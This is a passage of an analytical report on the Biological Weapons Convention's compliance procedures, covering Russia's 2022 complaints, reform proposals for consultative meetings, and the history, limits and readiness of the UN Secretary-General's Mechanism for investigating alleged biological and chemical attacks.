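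Jakob judged in 2023 that Russia had used both procedures without result and had made consensus at the 2022 review conference even harder to reach. She could not tell, however, whether members would have agreed on the other parts of a final declaration. Zanders adds that Russia blocked any mention of the consultative meeting, the Council's proceedings or their outcomes in the conference's final document.

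### The missing level between the two procedures

Jakob had described the underlying weakness long before. In 2005 Becker and colleagues examined how states handled suspected breaches of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. They found that going to the Security Council is so politically difficult that it can deter states from using the procedures at all. They concluded that states need a level between relatively weak bilateral consultation and a politically charged debate in the Council. In their view, an effective procedure requires independent experts to examine the facts and an actor who can credibly stand apart from national interests, neither of which the BWC provided.

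A formal consultative meeting partly fills the gap between bilateral consultation and a complaint to the Security Council, because it brings in states that are not involved in the dispute. But it has no investigators, and either side can block any conclusion. The Sverdlovsk case is good evidence of this gap. The United States correctly suspected a breach for over a decade, but never lodged a complaint with the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

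The hurdle did not deter Russia in 2022, however. A permanent member can veto measures against itself, and if it mainly wants an audience, it loses little when the Council rejects its complaint. The present arrangement may therefore discourage honest states with incomplete evidence more than states that make accusations for propaganda.

Better procedures would probably not have changed Russia's position. Its delegation drafted its complaint about the outcome on the first day, so it was probably not waiting for the facts. Inspectors could have answered Russia's objection that the UN was relying on unverified returns, but Russia has also rejected the findings of international chemical weapons investigators in Syria. There were practical obstacles too. A UN team would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter even the occupied areas, and evidence that had been in Russian hands for months would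 have had little forensic value.

An independent finding might have been more useful to the other states. The 12 that took no side were among those that argued that a verification procedure would resolve questions like Russia's. Some of the 25 silent states might also have found it easier to speak if they could cite an impartial report. The effect could have been modest, though, because not all the silent states were in doubt. Iraq and Jordan said nothing in public at the meeting but had endorsed the American and Ukrainian account of the cooperation a week earlier.

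The consultation arguably worked well enough without a finding. Dozens of governments rejected the allegations on the record, and more than 70 working papers are public, whereas the 1997 meeting officially left only a procedural report and a letter. The record also mattered in the Security Council, where several non-permanent members said that a state should not just resubmit evidence that had failed to convince an earlier meeting. Lentzos is less impressed, since fewer than half of the member states attended, and sees nothing to stop Russia from calling more meetings and wasting more time. The statements also record positions that some governments chose for political reasons, so they would be a poor substitute for an investigation if the facts were really in doubt.

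Zanders regards the consensus rule as the basic flaw. In The Trench he proposes that a consultative meeting decide by a qualified majority and that members commit to accepting the result, though he concedes that such a vote would be a collective political judgement rather than a statement of fact. The result would depend largely on how the majority was calculated. If the statements of 2022 had been votes, 44 states would have rejected the allegations and at most nine would have supported them. Those 44 were more than four-fifths of the states taking sides, but just under half of those present. Members would also have to adopt the new rule by consensus, so Russia could block it.

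He also wants to bar states from basing an Article VI complaint on evidence that another formal body has already found insufficient. The rule would have stopped the complaint of October 2022. It could also block a complaint based on a well-founded suspicion that an earlier meeting had dismissed for political reasons, so members would need to allow new analysis of old evidence.

### What the Working Group has drafted

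The October 2025 draft report of the BWC Working Group includes neither proposal, and its section on compliance and verification does not change Article V or Article VI procedures. It leaves the subject to a proposed new group, whose tasks would include "potential investigative measures able to rapidly and credibly look into allegations" of breaches while protecting security information and trade secrets. The draft's text on peaceful cooperation only repeats earlier conferences' view that Article V is an appropriate framework for consultation and requests for clarification.

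Delegates have agreed more readily on the need for investigations than on who could block them. CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025) reports that in August 2025 they shared the view that any future system must be able to investigate alleged use. Some wanted the proposed new group to work solely by consensus, while others complained that consensus was turning into a veto. A year later the chair set the role of consensus aside so that other talks could proceed. Delegates then provisionally settled most of the remaining points on what the group would discuss, through a compromise based on the treaty's prohibitions, CBW Events reports. Under the 2025 draft, the group would submit its recommendations to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner.

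## Investigations under the UN Secretary-General

BWC members have not agreed on investigations of their own, so the Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM) is the only international procedure for investigating an alleged biological attack. It is independent of the treaty and open to all UN members. It covers the use of chemical, biological and toxin weapons, but not their development or production, and the Secretary-General cannot force a state to let investigators in. In 2005 Becker, Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich proposed extending the Secretary-General's role to suspected breaches of the BWC itself. In her recent work, Jakob has the narrower aim of keeping the existing mechanism usable and independent.

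### How the mechanism works

The UNSGM grew out of American accusations that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) traces its development through UN resolutions. In 1980 the General Assembly voted 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to investigate the accusations. In 1982 it extended the request to chemical and biological attacks in general. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against both resolutions. Opposition faded after investigators confirmed chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war, and in 1987 the Assembly made the mechanism permanent without a vote. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) administers it under guidelines written in 1989.

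Any UN member can request an investigation. Under UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures*, the state should describe what aroused its suspicion, such as an outbreak of a disease foreign to the area, and give a timeline. The Secretary-General should announce a decision within 24 hours and can decline only in a few circumstances, for instance if there is too little evidence or the site is too dangerous. A team should leave within 48 hours of a decision to investigate.

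The UN has no permanent inspectors for these investigations. Governments nominate "qualified experts" for fieldwork, "expert consultants" to advise the Secretary-General, and laboratories to analyse samples. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs keeps the names on a confidential roster, from which the Secretary-General selects a team. After the UN has negotiated access with the host country, the team takes environmental and medical samples and interviews victims, witnesses and officials. Two laboratories analyse the samples, and a third can help if their results differ. The team has to account for every sample from collection to analysis, because an accused government may well challenge any gap in the record. The Secretary-General then reports the results to all UN members. The mandate for each mission determines whether the team also tries to identify the attacker.

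The guidelines expect states to give the team rapid access, but do not legally oblige them to. If the accused state refuses, investigators can work in a neighbouring country, for example by interviewing refugees. The Security Council can create a legal obligation, for BWC members under Article VI and for any state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but both routes are subject to a veto, unlike the UNSGM.

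### What past investigations showed

| Years | Place | Access and speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | Laos, Cambodia, Afghanistan | Accused governments refused entry | Inconclusive |
| 1984–88 | Iran and Iraq | Iran gave full access; Iraq refused entry after attacking its Kurdish population in 1988 | Chemical attacks confirmed |
| 1992 | Mozambique | Team reached the alleged sites | Inconclusive |
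| 1992 | Azerbaijan | Team investigated at Armenia's request | No evidence of chemical weapons |
| 2013 | Syria | Team left five months after the first request | Chemical attacks confirmed in four of seven cases |

Access made the greatest difference. Without it, investigators in the early 1980s had to rely on contradictory witnesses and could not determine whether the "yellow rain" reported in Southeast Asia was a toxin weapon. Independent scientists later concluded that it probably had a natural cause. Investigators in Azerbaijan, by contrast, attributed the contamination to conventional weapons. Armenia had requested that investigation to clear its name, so the mechanism can also help a state that is wrongly accused.

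Becker and colleagues concluded from the two 1992 cases that field investigations can work well if they start soon after the alleged attack. The Mozambique case supports this less strongly than the Azerbaijan case. The symptoms in Mozambique could have come from chemicals or intense heat. Although the 2005 report treats the accusation as largely dispelled, Jakob and her co-authors now class the result as inconclusive. Becker and colleagues also noted that states faced almost no political consequences for refusing entry.

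No state has yet asked for an investigation of an attack with bacteria or viruses. Such a case would be harder because these agents occur naturally, so finding one at the site would not prove an attack. Investigators would have to look for anomalies, such as an unusual strain, season or group of victims. A delay like the one in Syria could also hinder the investigation more, since an outbreak might be over before the team arrived.

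### The interim mechanism proposed in 2005

By 2005 the UN had not updated its expert lists or guidelines for 16 years, and Becker and colleagues called the mechanism merely "virtual". Even a modernised version would have applied only after an attack. The British government had suggested in 2002 that investigators also be allowed to inspect suspicious facilities. Other proposals would have created a permanent successor to UNMOVIC, the UN commission that had searched Iraq for banned weapons. Becker and colleagues doubted that governments would accept a large inspectorate, particularly because the United States opposed any new institution. They took up a more modest proposal from the Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament for a small technical unit inside the UN's disarmament department (now UNODA).

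The proposal had four elements, which states could adopt separately:

- The Secretary-General would investigate suspected breaches of the BWC, including secret development and production.
- A permanent unit of experts would collect and assess the evidence.
- Stronger CBMs would supply the unit with information.
- States would try to establish the BWC's bans on possessing and transferring biological weapons as customary international law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

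The legal basis for the investigations was Article 99 of the UN Charter, which allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council any matter that he or she believes may threaten international peace and security. Becker and colleagues reasoned that this right implies a right to gather the necessary information. They argued that the right to gather information also covers states outside the BWC, because Article 99 does not depend on any treaty and the Council had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace in 1992 and 2004. The argument is convincing for examining documents and asking questions, but an implied right to investigate does not oblige a government to open its laboratories.

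Customary law was meant to strengthen this basis. It arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The ban on using biological weapons already had this status, but in the authors' view the bans on possession and transfer did not. They suggested that sympathetic governments search UN resolutions and review conference documents for evidence of such a rule, commission legal opinions, and campaign for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, like the one on nuclear weapons in 1996. Most states have already joined the BWC, however, so their restraint may show only that they are complying with the treaty. The conduct of the few states outside it would be stronger evidence.

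### From first suspicion to the Security Council

If a country's vaccine plant started importing far more culture medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow microbes, than its known production required, the expert unit might notice this in trade data and compare it with the country's CBM return. Under the 2005 scheme, the Secretary-General could then discuss the imports with member states and, if they seemed serious enough, inform the Security Council. Jakob and colleagues mention a precedent in Iraq, where a rise in imports of culture medium caught the attention of UN inspectors, who eventually uncovered a weapons programme.

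The suspicion could also come from a neighbouring state, which would first consult the accused government under Article V of the BWC. If the answer did not satisfy it, the state might still hesitate to complain to the Security Council, because it would have to accuse the other government publicly. It could instead give its evidence to the Secretary-General, whose experts would check the evidence against open sources and information from informal contacts. They could not normally visit the plant, because that would require the host's consent or a Council mandate.

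If the experts found that the plant had won a large order for cattle vaccine, which the CBM forms do not cover, the Secretary-General would inform the neighbour and take no further action. If the imports remained unexplained and the suspicion grew, the neighbour could complain to the Council under Article VI or leave it to the Secretary-General to act under Article 99. The Council's president would have to call a meeting and put the matter on the agenda, but any permanent member could veto a decision to investigate on site. An innocent state could shorten the process by inviting the experts in.

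### Staff, money and the veto

In May 2005 the disarmament department employed no biologists or biotechnologists, according to Becker and colleagues, who had interviewed its staff. Becker and colleagues proposed a unit with 20 to 25 new posts. Eight would go to biological experts, six to match UNMOVIC's biological staff and two more so that experts could regularly return to their own fields to keep up with research. One nuclear and one chemical expert would work with the existing international agencies for those weapons. Four to six specialists would cover missiles, for which there is no universal treaty, and team leaders and secretaries would fill the remaining posts. Between emergencies the unit would analyse CBM returns, write studies and help prepare UNSGM missions. It could also check intelligence that governments presented to the Council, which Becker and colleagues thought advisable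 after the errors over Iraq.

The unit is proposed as additional posts in an existing department, which avoids a Security Council veto. The General Assembly's advisory committee on budgets would examine the request and advise the Fifth Committee, which deals with the UN budget. The Assembly would then need a two-thirds majority to approve the posts. A permanent member of the Security Council could vote against them but could not block them alone. It also could not stop the experts from assessing a case against it, although it could still prevent the Council from acting on their findings.

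### Objections and replies

The lack of guaranteed access is the most serious weakness. Becker and colleagues admitted that working from submitted evidence and open sources was not fully satisfactory, but considered it a solid basis for dispelling or strengthening a suspicion. This seems too optimistic about a well-hidden programme, because a desk study that finds nothing may mean only that the state has been careful. A desk study can do much more when the accusation itself rests on documents. In 2022, for example, a standing unit could have compared Russia's supposedly secret papers on Ukraine with the versions already on public websites.

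Some advocates of a permanent inspectorate had already rejected placing it under the Secretary-General, who they thought lacked the independence and power to enforce decisions. Becker and colleagues answered that their unit would mainly assess evidence and that nobody would automatically suspect the Secretary-General of serving a national interest. The history of the UNSGM partly supports their argument. In the 1980s Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent investigators to Iran despite initial opposition from the United States and the Soviet Union. But the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto, so a Secretary-General seeking a second term has reason to be cautious.

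The authors expected resistance over cost, especially from developing countries, which tended to be wary of increases in the UN budget. They hoped that a small unit would be easier to accept and that interested governments would fund it voluntarily for some time. It could grow later if it proved useful. But voluntary funding might have undermined the unit's claim to independence if most of the money had come from Western states that were also likely to bring accusations.

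Finally, an interim mechanism might have given governments an excuse to abandon the protocol. The authors insisted that it was no permanent substitute and that binding measures could be added later, but they predicted that some non-aligned states would reject anything that looked like a replacement for the protocol. In 2024 Jakob and colleagues still described many non-aligned states as playing down the UNSGM at BWC meetings, presumably for this reason. But governments never set up the interim mechanism, and they still did not return to the protocol over the next two decades.

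Becker-Jakob, Müller and Wunderlich also presented the plan to an English-speaking audience in *While Waiting for the Protocol* (2005), but its central parts have not been carried out. The Secretary-General's mandate for investigations still covers only use, and UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes the UNSGM as "not a standing investigative body". The International Court of Justice has given no opinion on the BWC's bans. Jakob and her co-authors now think that the ban on possession "may have evolved into a universal norm", a slightly stronger claim than the 2005 view, though they do not call it law.

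### Protecting the existing mechanism

The UN did make the less controversial changes. The General Assembly encouraged updating the lists and guidelines in 2006, and the following year experts revised the technical appendices to take better account of biology. According to UNODA, they did not change the 1989 main text, recognising that a broad review would have to involve member states directly.

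Russia has pressed for such a review since 2020, arguing that the guidelines predate decades of technical change. Its first draft resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee would also have required allegations of biological attack to be handled only within the BWC framework, and so by the Security Council, where they would be subject to a veto. States rejected the draft by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. Iran supported the draft as a whole but voted against the paragraph on the Council, because it wanted the mechanism to stay independent of a body it considers dominated by the West. Russia dropped that paragraph from its 2021 and 2022 drafts, which also failed.

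Jakob and colleagues see these efforts as a threat to the mechanism's independence, which they consider one of its main strengths. They reply that the guidelines are general enough to fit new circumstances and worked in Syria and in a large exercise in Berlin. However, Syria was a chemical case and the exercise was a simulation, so the guidelines have not yet been shown to work in a real biological investigation. Russia has separately proposed that government experts write procedures for investigations under Article VI. This would fill a gap, but the investigations would remain subject to the veto, and Jakob and colleagues warn that a parallel system would apply different standards.

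They also point out that the roster lacks people skilled in interviewing, communication and media analysis, and that a UN team might get in the way of public health officials or police investigating the same outbreak. New laboratory methods can identify pathogens faster, but an automated test that outsiders cannot follow may not convince a hostile government. Artificial intelligence could help investigators sort open-source data, but it could also help others spread disinformation about the investigations.

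Their recommendations are mostly about maintaining the UNSGM. Governments should provide steady funding, nominate experts from under-represented regions and resist attempts to weaken the mechanism. UNODA should continue its training and exercises, and plan with health agencies and INTERPOL for parallel investigations. Researchers should study how new technology affects the mechanism. They do not revive the proposal for a permanent unit or ask for a wider mandate, because they expect new multilateral agreements to remain difficult and consider it crucial to preserve what exists. In 2005, Becker and colleagues still hoped to build something new without a treaty.

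The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, has more recently proposed a "Joint Assessment Mechanism" in the Secretary-General's office to investigate serious outbreaks of unknown origin. It would need less evidence of an attack than the UNSGM does. Jakob and colleagues agree that there is a gap in investigating such outbreaks but think the proposal's political, financial and technical feasibility needs more discussion.

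### The test of readiness in Berlin

Jakob and nine co-authors studied whether the UNSGM could handle a biological case. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Invernizzi et al., 2025) is based on an exercise that began with an online session in 2020 and continued with ten days in the field in Berlin in September 2022. UNODA chose 19 experts from 16 countries for the exercise, and ten observers evaluated their work.

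In the scenario, drug-resistant plague was spreading in a fictional country, mainly among refugees. The government suspected a hostile neighbour of attacking its reception centres and asked the Secretary-General to investigate. The team had to negotiate with officials, cross difficult borders, take samples, conduct interviews and deal with journalists. It had interpreters for the interviews, but its own members sometimes had to translate. At the end, its leader presented an interim report to people playing UN representatives.

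The authors conclude that the exercise showed the mechanism was operationally ready and that the experts understood the procedure well. They also found that the team needed better planning, a clearer chain of command and more practice with its equipment. It had to prioritize sites and samples more carefully and get more information from interviews. Members were unsure what support to expect from the UN's internal task force. The evaluators also recommended training in coping with attacks on social media. UNODA and its partners have since created courses on sampling, interviewing and shipping infectious material, and a package to help experts prepare for deployment.

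All the authors disclose that they helped to organise or evaluate the exercise. A more important limitation is that UNODA chose the participants partly because they had taken its basic course, so their performance is weak evidence of how the rest of the roster would perform. Because the exercise was planned long in advance, it also could not test whether the UN can send a team within 48 hours. The host country in the scenario had asked for the investigation, which made access easier than it would be in the territory of an accused state.

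### What has improved and what is missing

The roster is in far better condition than in 2005. The July issue of UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) lists 649 qualified experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories. But of the 92 laboratories on the roster in November 2024, 47 were in the group of Western European and other states and only one was in Latin America and the Caribbean. That Western group also supplied 250 of the 637 experts in UNODA's regional breakdown. An accused government could use this imbalance to dismiss a team's findings, even though the Secretary-General can choose a more balanced team from the roster.

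Training courses began in 2009, and UNODA launched its present programme in 2022. It has since held seven basic courses, the latest for 16 people in Johannesburg in July 2026. If the other courses were about the same size, the programme has trained about 110 experts, or about a sixth of the 649 on the roster that month. Other experts trained before 2022, but some of them have probably left the roster. In December 2025, UNODA listed 660 qualified experts.

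Laboratories now practise together too. Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland has run workshops for them since 2015, and participants are building a database of reference genomes to help identify pathogens. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, sends out test samples of toxins, bacteria and viruses so that laboratories can check the quality of their results.

Much of this depends on a few donors. The newsletter lists six governments that recently gave support, including the United Kingdom, which gave an additional $847,500 in March 2026. It also lists five UNODA team members, including a branch chief and a programme assistant. None of the five has a scientific job title, whereas Becker and colleagues had wanted eight biological experts in addition to other staff.

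Training cannot secure access either. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, held a workshop in December 2025, and its *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations* advises planners to assume that the next team will work in a hostile environment, with no guarantee of entry or safety.
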